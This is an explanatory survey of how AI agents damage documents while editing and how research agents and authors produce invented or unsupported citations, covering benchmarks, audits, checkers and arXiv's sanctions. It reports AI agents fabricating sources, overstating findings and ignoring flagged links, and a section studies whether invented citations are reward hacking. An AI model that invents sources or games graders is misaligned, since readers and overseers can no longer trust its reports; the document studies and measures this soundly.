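NC-Bench's *Text Editing* ranking, for example, covers 200 models, including Claude Opus 5.5. They score 95.6 percent on average for preserving content, and the best score 100. This is consistent with the results above, since GPT 5.4 also kept 94.3 percent after its first two edits. The test has only 18 scenarios, and scores are already near the maximum. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, ranks second overall.

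*DocOps* (2026) is closer to the question. It has 210 editing tasks on documents in their native file formats and scores whether the agent preserved the document's structure. Several combinations of model and agent software did substantially worse on tasks that required keeping track of more steps, and they repeatedly failed to verify the specific thing the task was about. These results make it less likely that the simplicity of the agent in DELEGATE-52 explains the whole loss. However, *DocOps* is also a simulation, and no user answers questions or corrects the agent along the way.

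### Reading every diff or comparing versions

If a few bad edits cause most of the damage, an operator could try to catch it by reading the diff after each edit. If Gemini 3.1 Pro makes 20 edits to each of 100 documents, the reviewer has 2,000 diffs to read. Large failures occur in about 38 of the documents, and if each has only one, about one diff in 50 contains a large failure. Radar observers became slow to respond in this situation. A reviewer who instead compares each finished document with its original makes 100 comparisons and finds serious damage in more than a third of them, often enough to keep the reviewer alert.

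A reviewer who reads the diff after each instruction knows what that instruction should have changed, and the operator can undo a bad edit before the agent builds on it. In the worst-scoring round trips of DELEGATE-52, about 8 percent of the instructions referred to content that earlier errors had destroyed, so they were impossible to follow. An operator who finds the damage only after 20 edits may have to go back to an old version and redo the good edits made since.

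A diff is also least useful for the riskiest edits. When an agent splits a ledger, the diff shows every entry disappearing from one file and appearing in another, and the train ticket for 48 dollars looks like any other line. It is easier to catch the wrong ticket amount by checking that the number of entries and the total are the same before and after the split. Those figures don't reveal a changed date or payee, so the safest check is to have a program match the entries one by one, as the benchmark's own software does.

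Asking another model whether two versions mean the same is less reliable than detailed scoring. Laban and colleagues tried this with GPT 5.4 on about 4,600 pairs of documents of similar length. Its ratings correlated at only 0.47 with the detailed scores, and models used this way tended to rate damaged documents too highly because they looked so much like the originals. A person skimming the two versions could easily make the same mistake.

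The numbers, quotations and citations in a report should rarely change during editing. An operator can keep a copy of the last version a person read and have a simple program list these items in both that copy and the current version. The reviewer then checks only the items that have vanished, appeared or changed. For the heat pump report, this would catch the price that went from 8,400 to 4,800 euros. It would also catch the deleted clause about buildings put up after 1990, because the year would be missing from the new list. It wouldn't catch "may" turning into "will" outside a quotation, so someone still has to read the changed sentences. A person who reads only the final text has little chance of noticing any of these changes.

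Some recent research builds this comparison into its tests and tools. *WordInferBench* (2026), which tests Claude Code, Codex and Kimi CLI on Word documents, scores the requested change separately from everything the agent should have left alone. An output passes the second test only if the software finds no difference in any part it checks.

*RevGuard* (2026) sets limits before the edit by turning the operator's instruction into a contract that lists what the agent may change and what it must preserve. The contract applies to one version of the document and to the exact preview of the new text, and the agent cannot quietly widen it while an edit is waiting. The researchers also tested merging changes after a review with Git, the most common version control software. Some merges let in planted faults without reporting a conflict, including damage to content the agent should have preserved.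 Git reports a conflict when two changes overlap in the text, but it has no information about which changes the operator allowed.

Reviewers can also cause damage. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) found that agents doing correct work often damaged it after being falsely accused of an error. If a reviewer wrongly questions a figure, the agent may replace it with an incorrect one, so a revision made in response to a comment needs to be compared with the earlier version like any other. This comparison only shows what changed, so it won't reveal an error that has been there since the first draft, such as a citation to a survey that doesn't support the claim.

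## Research agents that write reports with citations

A research agent's first draft can contain invented sources and unsupported citations. Tests from 2026 show rapid progress in reducing invented sources, and simple software can find most of those that remain, but unsupported citations are still common.

### From search result to citation

A research agent needs only a few tools. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) reduces them to three: searching the web, fetching a page and stopping. A search returns titles, addresses and snippets of text, while a fetch returns the page itself.

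Errors can enter before the agent starts writing. If it relies on a search snippet and never fetches the page, it misses the context. A snippet about falling installation prices may come from a paragraph about new houses, so it wouldn't support a claim about heat pumps in rented flats.

In larger systems, the material then passes through several agents. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a game of telephone and traces errors in MS-Agent, TrajectoryKit and Nvidia's AI-Q, the three top-ranked open-source systems on a standard test for research agents. In each system, searcher agents condense the pages, researcher agents turn the results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. MS-Agent also has a reporter agent, which writes one chapter at a time.

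The researchers ran 20 questions from that test and sampled up to ten sentences per agent for each question. They then compared each sentence with the material that agent had received. This is the percentage with a mistake at each step:

| Step | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying passages from one page | 3.8 | 6.4 | – |
| Summarising one page | – | 0.9 | 14.9 |
| Summarising all the results of a search | 62.0 | – | – |
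| Writing notes | 70.8 | 46.6 | 50.0 |
| Writing chapters | – | 61.6 | – |
| Assembling the final report | 30.9 | 16.8 | 92.5 |

Some of these mistakes are hallucinations, in which some or all of a sentence goes beyond the material the agent received. In the others, the agent loses track of its sources. It may rely on a note that had no citation, drop a citation, or keep only one of the two citations a sentence needs.

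All three systems did best when an agent worked on a single page, and much worse when it combined several. The choice of model may explain part of the difference, since AI-Q and MS-Agent use weaker models for the notes than for the final report. But the task seems to matter too, because MS-Agent's single-page summaries were almost free of mistakes even though they came from GPT-5 nano, the weakest model in that system.

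Later agents often repeated earlier errors. In one case a searcher invented a claim, and the researcher and the orchestrator both repeated it accurately. In another, unsupported statistics were copied word for word into the report, along with a citation that did not support them.

### Whether the source exists

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked the web addresses that ten models gave as sources when answering 100 research questions. The models, all from 2024 or 2025, were two research agents, from Google and OpenAI, and eight chatbots with web search. The counts for the individual models add up to 23,269 addresses.

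A program requested each address. If the request failed or returned an error, the program looked for the address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. The researchers classed failed addresses with an archived copy as dead links, because the copy shows that the page once existed, and those without one as invented. They did not count the particular error code that many sites use to block automated visitors as a failure, because nearly all pages that return it open normally in a browser.

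Between 5.4 and 18.5 percent of the addresses did not open, depending on the model, and between 3.0 and 13.3 percent appeared to be invented. Both rates were highest for Google's research agent. It also cited the most sources, about 113 per question, so an average answer contained about 15 invented addresses (113 × 0.133). OpenAI's agent cited about 41 sources per question and invented 3.5 percent of them, or between one and two per answer.

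The researchers describe their estimates of how many cited pages are invented as lower bounds. That claim is too strong, because the method also counts a real page as invented if the archive never saved it. Other choices in the method, such as leaving out sites that block automated visitors, lower the estimates, and the net effect is unclear.

Separating invented addresses from dead links also hints at how each system works. For four of OpenAI's chatbots, every failed address was apparently invented, which suggests that those addresses did not come from search results. About two-thirds of the failures of OpenAI's research agent were dead links, so it had probably found real pages through an out-of-date search index. Rao and colleagues suspect that some agents blend the addresses of retrieved pages into plausible new ones, but could not confirm this without access to the internal workings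 of commercial systems.

The share of links that fail also varies by subject. In a second set of 168,021 addresses, from three models with web search, 5.4 percent of those on business failed to open, compared with 11.4 percent on theology. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate was 4.0 percent in mathematics and 17.4 percent in healthcare. An operator therefore can't assume that a model whose links mostly work in one field will do as well in another.

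### Automatic link checking

Most of these failures are easy to fix. Rao and colleagues wrote a link checker of just 83 lines of code that labels each address as live, dead, probably invented or unknown. They gave it to three models as a tool while the models answered 435 questions, so that the models could test their own links and replace the bad ones. The share of addresses that failed to open changed as follows:

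| Model | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1 | 0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9 | 0.8 |

(A separate breakdown of the same experiment puts GPT-5.1's probably invented addresses at 1.8 percent, so the 0.6 may be slightly optimistic.)

The checker could not classify between 10 and 20 percent of the addresses, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visitors. When the researchers opened 600 of these in a real browser, 89 percent were either live or blocked but accessible. A person would therefore find few bad links among the unclassified addresses, but the checker can't identify which ones are bad.

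A tool like this also depends on the model acting on the results. GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, called the checker but kept proposing addresses the checker had already flagged. After up to 14 rounds of correction, 48 invented addresses remained. An operator can avoid this by running the checker separately after the agent has finished and withholding any report with failed links.

The experiment did not measure whether the replacement links supported the sentences that cited them. A model that receives an error for one address can substitute any live page on the same subject, and the link checker will accept it. Repairing links can therefore replace an invented source with a real one that does not support the sentence.

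### Newer models and invented sources

All the models in these tests are now old. In *The shelf life of LLM findings* (November 2026), Queen and Zou retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they ran the same set-up on every model, fitted a trend over the release dates and estimated how much of the original effect remained at the end of September 2026. They called a finding expired if a fifth or less of the effect remained. Of the 50 findings, 22 had expired, 17 had weakened, eight had persisted and three had become stronger.

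In 2023, William Walters and Esther Wilder asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, for short literature reviews and tried to find every work it cited. They found that 55 percent of the citations were fake. That finding is now out of date. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which rarely produced a fake citation.

The label "expired" would be weaker evidence by itself, because a fifth of 55 percent is still 11 percent, and a finding can expire on the fitted trend while some models still show the effect strongly. But the results for individual models are better than the label requires. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026), a commentary on the study, describes the leading models as at or approaching zero.

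Queen and Zou found that some current models still invent citations, so the result may not apply to a cheaper model that an operator has chosen. False statements about niche subjects and invented names of software packages had become less common but had not disappeared. Heat pumps in one city's rented flats are a niche subject, and the local studies that a report on them needs may be few or hard to find.

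These results are compatible with the high rates Rao and colleagues measured. Most of the difference probably comes from the age of the models, but the tasks differ too. A literature review cites a handful of well-known works, while a research agent may attach 100 web addresses to a long report. A citation can also name a real work but give the wrong address for it. A late-2026 research agent probably invents far fewer addresses than its 2025 predecessors, but a good result on short reviews doesn't show that the rate is zero in long reports.

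Agents can also copy invented references from real papers. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) estimates that scientific papers from 2025 alone contain nearly 147,000 invented references.

### Whether the source supports the sentence

Hirsch and colleagues also used GPT-5 mini to judge whether the cited pages supported each sentence in the finished reports that needed a citation. It used the copies that the agents had retrieved, so a page that later changed or disappeared could not affect the result. The citations fully supported 58.7 percent of these sentences in AI-Q's reports, 28.5 percent in MS-Agent's and 7.1 percent in TrajectoryKit's.

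This doesn't mean that all the other sentences were false. A true sentence fails the test if it has no citation or if the citation points to the wrong place. MS-Agent, for instance, sometimes cited its own internal notes by number instead of the original sources. To separate these cases, the researchers traced failed sentences back through the system to the agent that had made the mistake. Combining the two sets of results gives a rough estimate of how many sentences went beyond the evidence:

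| System | Sentences supported by their citations (%) | Hallucinations among traced errors (%) | Implied share of all sentences (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7 | 31 | 13 |
| MS-Agent | 28.5 | 11 | 8 |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1 | 95 | 88 |

For AI-Q, 41.3 percent of sentences failed, and 31 percent of those failures is about 13 percent of all sentences. The figures for AI-Q and MS-Agent are probably too low because the tracing starts at the final report and stops at the first mistake it finds. If a researcher invents a claim and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the method records only the missing citation. That combination may be fairly common in AI-Q, where more than half of the sampled sentences in the researchers' notes contained a hallucination.

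TrajectoryKit runs entirely on a small model, gpt-oss-20b. Its orchestrator often invented a precise statistic and cited a real source that did not contain it. Its reports still got quality scores close to MS-Agent's, so a good overall score does not show that a report's sources support its claims.

The sample has only 20 questions and leaves out figures in tables, and the measurements depend on an AI judge. To test the method for classifying mistakes, the researchers had two people label the same 50 sentences from AI-Q and a third person settle disagreements. The method chose the same label as the people in 76 percent of cases. It agreed with the final human labels somewhat less than the two people agreed with each other, scoring 0.62 against their 0.71 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. This test covered only the types of mistake in one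 system and did not directly check the percentages for finished reports.

The support rates Zhu and colleagues reported for FS-Researcher came from a different automatic test, so they can't be ranked against these. But they show that the choice of model can change the rate within a single system.

Hirsch and colleagues also tried two small changes to AI-Q. In one, they gave the orchestrator passages copied from the sources instead of the researchers' notes. In the other, they added an instruction not to use information without a citation. Over 50 questions, each change raised the share of supported sentences from 64.5 percent to just under 70 percent, without a significant change in quality. The standard errors were three to four points, so the true gain could be much smaller or even zero. With either change, about three sentences in ten still lacked full support.

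### A claim stronger than its source

Suppose a research agent writes that research agents invent web addresses more often than chatbots with search, and cites Rao and colleagues. The link opens, the title and names are correct, and the abstract contains nearly the same statement. In the paper, the two research agents together invented 10.7 percent of their addresses and the eight chatbots 4.8 percent, and a statistical test shows that the difference is far too large to be chance. A reviewer who checked only this much would mark the sentence as supported.

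But two agents are too few to support such a general claim, and their rates differ widely. Google's agent invented 13.3 percent of its addresses and OpenAI's agent 3.5 percent, a lower rate than six of the eight chatbots. The combined rate of 10.7 percent mostly reflects Google's agent, which supplied 11,309 of the 15,430 addresses.

It would be more accurate to say that, among models from 2024 and 2025, Google's research agent invented 13.3 percent of its addresses and OpenAI's 3.5 percent, compared with 3.0 to 8.8 percent for eight chatbots with search. But an agent shortening a section may well change this back to the first version, which is shorter and more striking.

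*CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, adds a verdict to the three that Chen and colleagues used. Its AI judge can return partial support when a source supports only one part of a claim. The judge has to preserve the conditions, dates and denominators, and it can't count a citation as support just because other sources show that the claim is true. Under these rules, the agent's sentence gets partial support at best, but to reach that verdict the judge has to detect that the sentence covers all research agents while the data cover only two.

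This kind of overstatement was already common in shorter texts. *AI chatbots often misrepresent scientific studies* (Dolan, 2025) reports on research in which popular chatbots often stated findings more broadly than the original studies had. Newer models did so more often, and asking for accuracy made the problem worse. The models tested are also old now, so the results may not hold for current ones. But the effect of asking for accuracy is a reason to test that instruction before relying on it.

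### Whether training rewards invented citations

Models might invent citations because they don't know the real ones, or because training encourages it. If a grader prefers answers that cite sources but doesn't check whether the sources exist, a model can get higher grades by inventing some. This would be a form of reward hacking, in which a model does well on the measure used in training but worse at what the measure is supposed to represent.

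Naboulsi (2026) tested this idea in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, registering the predictions and analysis before collecting any data. The main experiment compared 12 versions of open models at successive stages of training. The earliest versions, called base models, have learned only to continue text. Developers then post-train them to follow instructions and give answers that people or automatic graders prefer. None of the models could search the web.

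The 900 questions covered US federal case law, academic research and medicine. A third called for well-known sources, a third for obscure but real ones, and a third for sources that did not exist. Naboulsi predicted that if models invent citations because training rewards it, invented citations should increase most after post-training on questions about obscure sources, where a model is unlikely to remember the real citation but is expected to have one.

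Post-training increased fabrication. On the obscure questions, the estimated share of answers with an invented citation rose from 4.8 percent in base models to 56.7 percent at the final stage. But the prediction that fabrication would rise more steeply for the obscure questions than for the well-known ones failed. With 12 models, the experiment had only a 73 percent chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. Naboulsi added three more models, which raised the chance to 83 percent, and still did not find the effect.

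Most of the rise had occurred by the end of the first stage of post-training, in which models learn from example answers. This also fits poorly with a simple explanation based on rewards, because the stages that train a model on preferences and scores come later. Comparisons with the base models are complicated, though, because those models rarely cited anything and so had fewer opportunities to invent a source.

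Changing only the prompt produced the clearest result. When Naboulsi asked post-trained models for at least two citations, the share of answers with an invented citation rose from 34 to 74 percent. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning sources raised it only to about 45 percent, so length alone does not explain the effect. Reward hacking could explain it, but so could simple instruction-following, since a model that has learned to follow instructions and can't look anything up will still try to supply the two citations.

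Naboulsi also trained a simple grader on surface features of citations, without information on whether the sources existed. It preferred the post-trained model's answer over the base model's in 86 percent of pairs. When both answers had the same number of citations, the preference nearly disappeared, though almost all of those pairs were ties. Such a grader mainly rewards the number of citations, so it could encourage fabrication. The experiment does not show that the graders used in real training encouraged fabrication, because Naboulsi did not change the reward during training.

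The answer is therefore "possibly, but not proven". The results come from open models that are much weaker than the current leading ones, and the invented-citation rates depend on an AI judge that was right about 80 percent of the time when it called a citation invented. Naboulsi also planned to count real works cited for claims they don't support, but the judge never returned that verdict, so the experiment provides no evidence about how common such citations are.

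### Permission to abstain

In another version of the prompt, Naboulsi told the models that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation and that they should say when they were unsure instead of guessing. With this prompt, 31.9 percent of answers contained any citation, compared with 67.7 percent under the neutral prompt. Total citations fell by almost half, from 9,414 to 4,950.

The drop in citations probably prevented some fabrication, since an answer without citations can't contain invented ones. But it doesn't show that the remaining citations were more reliable, and some of the missing ones may have been real. Naboulsi also says these models almost never declined to answer outright, so many of them apparently answered without citations instead. In a report, that would replace an invented source with an uncited claim.

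A stricter method is to require evidence before the agent can answer. *MuninAI* (Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti, 2026) describes a research assistant that answers questions from a scientific group's collection of papers. The agent that reads the papers has to produce a supporting sentence from the text or abstain. To test the system, the researchers removed the paper that contained the answer to each question and cut off internet access. With two of the three models, the system then abstained on about nine in ten of the questions it had previously answered correctly. With gpt-oss-20b, the small model that did so badly in TrajectoryKit, it abstained on about eight in ten. The researchers also asked the system about 300 nonexistent papers, and it never invented a citation to its own collection.

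Each of these questions had a single source, and a long report is harder because many of its sentences combine several sources. Still, the result suggests that system design can make up for some of a small model's weaknesses. Fischer and colleagues also found that a restriction built into the software produced a behaviour that two attempts at instructions had failed to produce.

For the heat pump report, an operator could require the agent to save a quotation for each cited claim and to mark any claim for which it finds none, so that a reviewer can see where evidence is missing. If the brief instead demands two sources for every claim, the agent has a reason to cite whatever it can find.

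### What software can check and what needs a reader

If a report gives a web address for each source, software can usually tell whether the source exists. The best record to check against is the agent's own log. Hirsch and colleagues compared every cited address with the list of pages the system had retrieved and discarded any address not on the list. This avoids the gaps in public archives and also catches citations of real pages that the agent never opened.

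References that consist only of names, a title and a year are harder to check. Naboulsi first used a program that looked up citations in five databases, and it agreed with a human check on only 46 percent of a sample of 50. Adding an AI judge with web search raised agreement to 96 percent on that sample, but agreement was only 72 percent on a later, more difficult sample of 150. In the later sample, eight of the 20 citations that passed the database check were fabricated. A fabricated citation can pass, for example, if it combines a real title with another paper's authors and the program matches only the title. A person still has to look at references that the software can't match in full.

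A person has to check whether a source supports a claim, although software can prepare the work. A program can confirm that a quotation appears word for word in a saved page and that the page contains the figure 8,400, but it can't reliably determine whether 8,400 euros is the price for a flat or for a detached house. An AI judge can attempt this and may help decide which sentences a person should read first. But the method that Hirsch and colleagues used disagrees with people on about a quarter of sentences, so a pass from it is not enough to release a report. It is also better if the judge is a different model from the one that wrote the text, because Queen and Zou found that AI judges' preference for their own output had become stronger.

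The people who labelled sentences for Hirsch and colleagues needed about ten minutes per sentence. At that rate, a report with 300 cited sentences would take 50 hours to check. An ordinary check should be faster, because the labellers had to search through everything the agent had received and choose between six labels. A reviewer who can't check every sentence should start with precise statistics and sentences that combine several sources, since those were weak points in the systems tested.

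A sentence may be fully supported by its source even when the source is unreliable. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, found no benchmark that checks every step from the claim to the citation, the cited passage and the source's reliability. If the heat pump report accurately quotes a manufacturer's brochure on running costs, the link will open and the quotation will match, but a reader still has to decide whether a manufacturer's estimate is good enough for the city.

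## Invented references in published scientific papers

Several people could notice an invented reference in a scientific paper: the author, any co-authors, the moderators of a preprint server (a website where researchers post papers before peer review), the peer reviewers and the journal's copy-editors. An audit from May 2026 nevertheless estimates that papers from 2025 in four large collections contain 146,932 invented references. The audit doesn't show whether an author let an agent draft the whole text, asked a chatbot for one citation, or copied a false reference from somebody else's paper.

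### How the audit counted

Yin and five colleagues extracted 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. They checked only the titles, searching for each one in an index built from two scholarly databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and found a match for 95.1 percent.

Many of the remaining references were news articles or other non-academic sources, or had titles that the program had misread. The researchers used a language model to remove the non-academic entries, which cut the unmatched share to 2.33 percent. They then extracted the titles again, which cut it to 1.54 percent, and searched Google Scholar for the rest. A reference also passed this last check if several papers cited a work with the same title, so an invented reference that had already spread from paper to paper could count as real.

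Some real references still failed to match, because of odd formatting or gaps in the databases. The share that failed was fairly stable until late 2022 and then rose, and the researchers count only the rise as invented references. For example, if 10 in every 1,000 references failed to match in 2021 and 14 fail now, the estimate is four invented references per 1,000, although nobody can tell which of the 14 are invented.

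These are the estimates for August 2025, the last month with data:

| Collection | References checked (millions) | Invented (%) | Invented that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv (physics, mathematics, computing) | 44.1 | 0.39 | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 21.2 | 0.21 | 478 |
| SSRN (social sciences, law, humanities) | 26.8 | 1.91 | 767 |
| PubMed Central (journal articles, mostly biomedical) | 19.2 | 0.27 | 8,140 |

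The August numbers add up to about 12,700. To reach 146,932 for the whole year, the researchers assumed that the trend continued until December. Almost two-thirds of the August total, 8,140, comes from PubMed Central, and so from papers that had already passed peer review. The researchers checked only a tenth of that collection's recent papers. This sample held roughly 280,000 references a month, and 0.27 percent of that is under 800, so the 8,140 must be an estimate for the full collection.

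The method works only if nothing else raised the unmatched share after 2022. If authors had started citing more obscure works that databases miss, it would count those references as invented too. But arXiv subfields with stronger signs of AI-assisted writing had more unmatched references (a correlation of 0.44), and so did individual papers with such signs. Language models are therefore the most likely cause of most of the rise.

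*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) compares these results with a *Lancet* audit of biomedical papers. The audit checked 97.1 million references that had a PubMed number or a DOI, a permanent identifier for a publication. It called a reference fabricated only if the identifier led to a different work and the title appeared in no major database. It found 4,046 fabricated references between January 2023 and February 2026, about half the number Yin's team estimates for PubMed Central in August 2025 alone. Part of the gap probably exists because the audit skipped references without an identifier, and an invented work has no record to take one from.

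Both audits show a steep rise in invented references. In the *Lancet* audit, one paper in 2,828 had a fabricated reference in 2023 and one in 277 in early 2026. But the two audits' estimates of how common invented references are differ more than tenfold, so the figure of 146,932 is much less certain than the trend.

### A count by hand

Small studies can confirm individual cases. *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2027) examined 113,588 references from computing-education papers published since 2021. Software compared them with the records of the publisher, the Association for Computing Machinery, and the researchers narrowed the mismatches to 464 candidates. They searched for each one by hand, and a second person checked any they could not find. Only 30 references were invented, and they appeared in 14 papers, all from 2025 or 2026.

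The proceedings of one conference, the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, contained 3 invented references in 3 papers in 2025, and 17 in 7 papers in 2026. If the two proceedings were of similar size, the rise from 3 affected papers to 7 could easily be chance. A single paper at another conference contained 7 invented references.

Of the 30 invented references in the computing-education sample, 13 were entirely fictitious and 17 combined a real title with false authors. Title matching would have accepted all 17. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses such cases but consider them relatively minor. The sample suggests that title matching may miss a large share of invented references, although it is small and the researchers looked specifically for mismatched authors.

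### From the author to the printed page

Authors may miss invented references because they copy reference data into their papers without checking it. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) surveyed researchers for *GhostCite*, and in 39 of the 94 valid responses (41.5 percent), the researcher admitted to doing this. The data are in BibTeX, a format with labelled fields for author, title, year and so on, which software turns into an entry in the reference list.

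This habit better explains how errors spread than how they start, because most respondents get their references from Google Scholar, which usually lists real works. A finding more relevant to invented references is that 13 of the 75 respondents who used AI tools cited AI-suggested papers without reading them. The true shares may be higher, since people tend to under-report careless habits.

Even a respectable source can supply a wrong reference. Sixteen papers at leading AI conferences cite a 2020 paper, known as AugMix, under a title it never had. Xu and colleagues traced the wrong title to the "cite" button on OpenReview, a website where conferences review papers. The sixteen papers' authors may have copied it from there.

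Yin and colleagues found much higher rates of invented references in papers by one author or a small team than in papers by large teams. More readers may catch more errors, but experience could also explain part of the difference. Senior authors on arXiv papers with invented references had published 62 percent fewer papers before 2023 than senior authors on comparable papers.

To study the next check, moderation, the researchers obtained 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv had rejected. By August 2025, 2.2 percent of the references in rejected manuscripts were invented, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. Moderators don't systematically check reference lists, so they probably rejected most of these papers for other faults. An estimated 78.8 percent of invented references still got through moderation.

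The team traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions and found that 85.3 percent of the invented references remained. Peer review, editing and copy-editing together had removed about 15 percent, but the figure doesn't separate their effects. It also leaves out papers that journals rejected, so peer review may stop more invented references than this suggests. If both rates applied to the same papers, 67 of every 100 invented references in submitted manuscripts would reach print (0.788 × 0.853).

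Most reviewers don't regard checking references as their job. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 23 of 30 reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly, and 24 had never suspected a fake one. When asked who was mainly responsible for accurate citations, 86 of the 94 respondents named authors and three named reviewers. This is understandable when a paper has 30 to 50 references and the reviewer also has to judge the research. The 16 researchers took about a month to check 2,530 suspicious references by hand.

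A check after peer review can find invented references that the reviewers missed. Badalova and Mayr report that the organisers of ACL 2026, a language technology conference, checked the final versions of accepted papers and found that more than 100 cited nonexistent works.

### Partly correct references

Denny and colleagues found a reference that gives the correct title, conference and DOI for "Programming Is Hard – Or at Least It Used to Be", but lists three prominent researchers in the field who did not write it. Anyone who searches for the title or follows the DOI finds a real publication on the right subject and has to compare the names to see the error. A wrong DOI next to a correct title is just as easy to miss if the reader only searches for the title.

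Web search doesn't prevent such errors. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash search tools and asked them for BibTeX entries for 931 real papers, supplying each paper's title and authors. The models, which newer ones have since overtaken, got 83.6 percent of the fields right, but only 50.9 percent of the entries were entirely correct.

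Some entries had the wrong author, title and venue because the model had described a different paper. Others had only one wrong field, such as a page number, which is harder to notice. Accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for famous ones, which suggests that the models relied on memory even when they could search.

To correct the errors, ordinary software fetched the official record from a database in a second step, and the model changed its entry to match. This raised the share of fully correct entries to 78.3 percent and made only 0.8 percent of entries worse. When the model searched and corrected in a single step, 4.8 percent got worse.

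### Detection tools and false alarms

Several free programs now check whole reference lists. Badalova and Mayr tested five of them on 104 references that they had verified by hand. Thirty-three of the references had problems, including wrong authors, wrong DOIs and nonexistent works.

| Tool | Problems found (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
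| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

RefChecker missed only one problem but also flagged half of the sound references. That many false alarms would make checking ordinary papers a serious burden, because invented references are rare in them. If four in 1,000 references were invented, roughly the audit's rate for arXiv, RefChecker would flag all or nearly all four at the test's rates, along with about 505 of the 996 real ones. Fewer than one flag in 100 would point to an invented reference. The test used only three documents, so the false-alarm rate could be very different on others.

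A less sensitive check produces a more manageable list. The program that Xu and colleagues built searches several sources for a reference's title before flagging it. It flagged 2,530 of 2.2 million references, and hand checking confirmed 739 of those (29 percent) as invalid. Because the program compares only titles, it accepts references that have a real title but false authors.

Many false alarms involve real works that are poorly indexed. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, ran a checker on 100 references from two academic search tools. It marked seven as particularly suspicious, but all seven were real. Some had no DOI, some had changed title between versions, and one had lost the word "Cite" from its title. The publisher's records that Denny and colleagues used listed the author Chesñevar as "Ches nevar". In a field that relies on local reports or older books, a missing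 database entry is weak evidence that a source doesn't exist.

The databases may also become less reliable as evidence that a source does exist. Yin and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries for works that exist only as citations in other papers. Someone who searches for an invented title may find such an entry and stop looking.

### arXiv's rule

In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a penalty for authors who submit unchecked output from a language model. They cannot submit to arXiv for a year, and after that a reputable peer-reviewed journal or conference must accept their papers before they can submit them. Grounds for the penalty include invented references and leftover remarks from the chatbot, such as an offer to revise the summary.

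arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, gave more detail to CERN Courier (2026) in July. The threshold is "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation". arXiv screens papers with a detection algorithm, and readers can report those it misses. After the year, the author can ask for reinstatement. The peer-review condition now sounds less automatic than in Dietterich's announcement: it applies in some cases, depending on the reason for the suspension, and typically ends after three accepted papers.

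arXiv usually holds all co-authors responsible, provided that they agreed to be listed. For a collaboration of thousands, it leaves the main penalty to the collaboration but may still suspend the person who submitted the paper. ScienceAlert objects that it seems harsh to ban dozens or hundreds of authors for one person's reference when each relies on colleagues to check their own specialty. It also points out that arXiv has no equivalent penalty for illogical arguments or poor evidence.

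In *Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?* (Grove, 2026), the economist Jim Miller compares an invented reference to driving three miles an hour over the limit. Miller argues that errors arise as co-authors pass a paper back and forth, and that citing a real work for something it doesn't say is much worse. In Miller's view, an invented reference is too obviously wrong to damage the literature.

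Miller may well be right about misused real sources, but the rest of the argument fits the evidence poorly. Papers by larger teams contain fewer invented references, and most invented references survive review, so they can't be obvious to reviewers.

The biologist David Sanders replies that authors who can't be bothered to check their references can't be trusted to have scrutinised their data. *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), a blog post written before the rule, argues that treating invented references as harmless to a paper's validity tempts authors to keep taking the risk. Neither argument shows that the findings of a paper with one false reference are usually wrong, and none of these studies tested that.

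The practical objection, that arXiv staff have to judge every case and handle every appeal, is harder to answer. The research-integrity specialist Reese Richardson raises it in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Punishing only a few offenders would save work but weaken the deterrent. In the audit, most affected papers had only a few false references hidden among real ones, which makes the problem worse for arXiv.

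arXiv can't hand the decision to a detection tool either. An author who copied the wrong AugMix title from OpenReview would look guilty to a program that matches titles. The high threshold protects such people, but it probably also spares many authors of partly correct references, which are easier to explain as honest mistakes.

### Why counts can rise while models improve

The number of invented references in published papers could keep growing for some time, even though the newest leading models rarely invent a citation in short literature reviews. The number depends on how many papers appear, how many of their references come from a model, and how often the model invents one. For example, if models supply 5 percent of references and invent 8 percent of those, 0.4 percent of all references are invented. If models later supply 20 percent and invent only 3 percent of those, the rate rises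 to 0.6 percent. If the number of papers also doubles, the number of invented references triples.

Monthly submissions to arXiv nearly doubled, from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026 (Gault, 2026). In October arXiv limited each researcher to two submissions a month but still received 42,000 new papers that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The share of references that were invented also rose in the audit, so growth in volume can't explain the whole increase.

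Better models also take time to reduce invented references in print, because a journal article published today may have been written a year or more ago with the models of that time. Some authors still use older or cheaper models without search. Others copy invented references from published papers, which a better model can prevent only if someone uses it to check the references.

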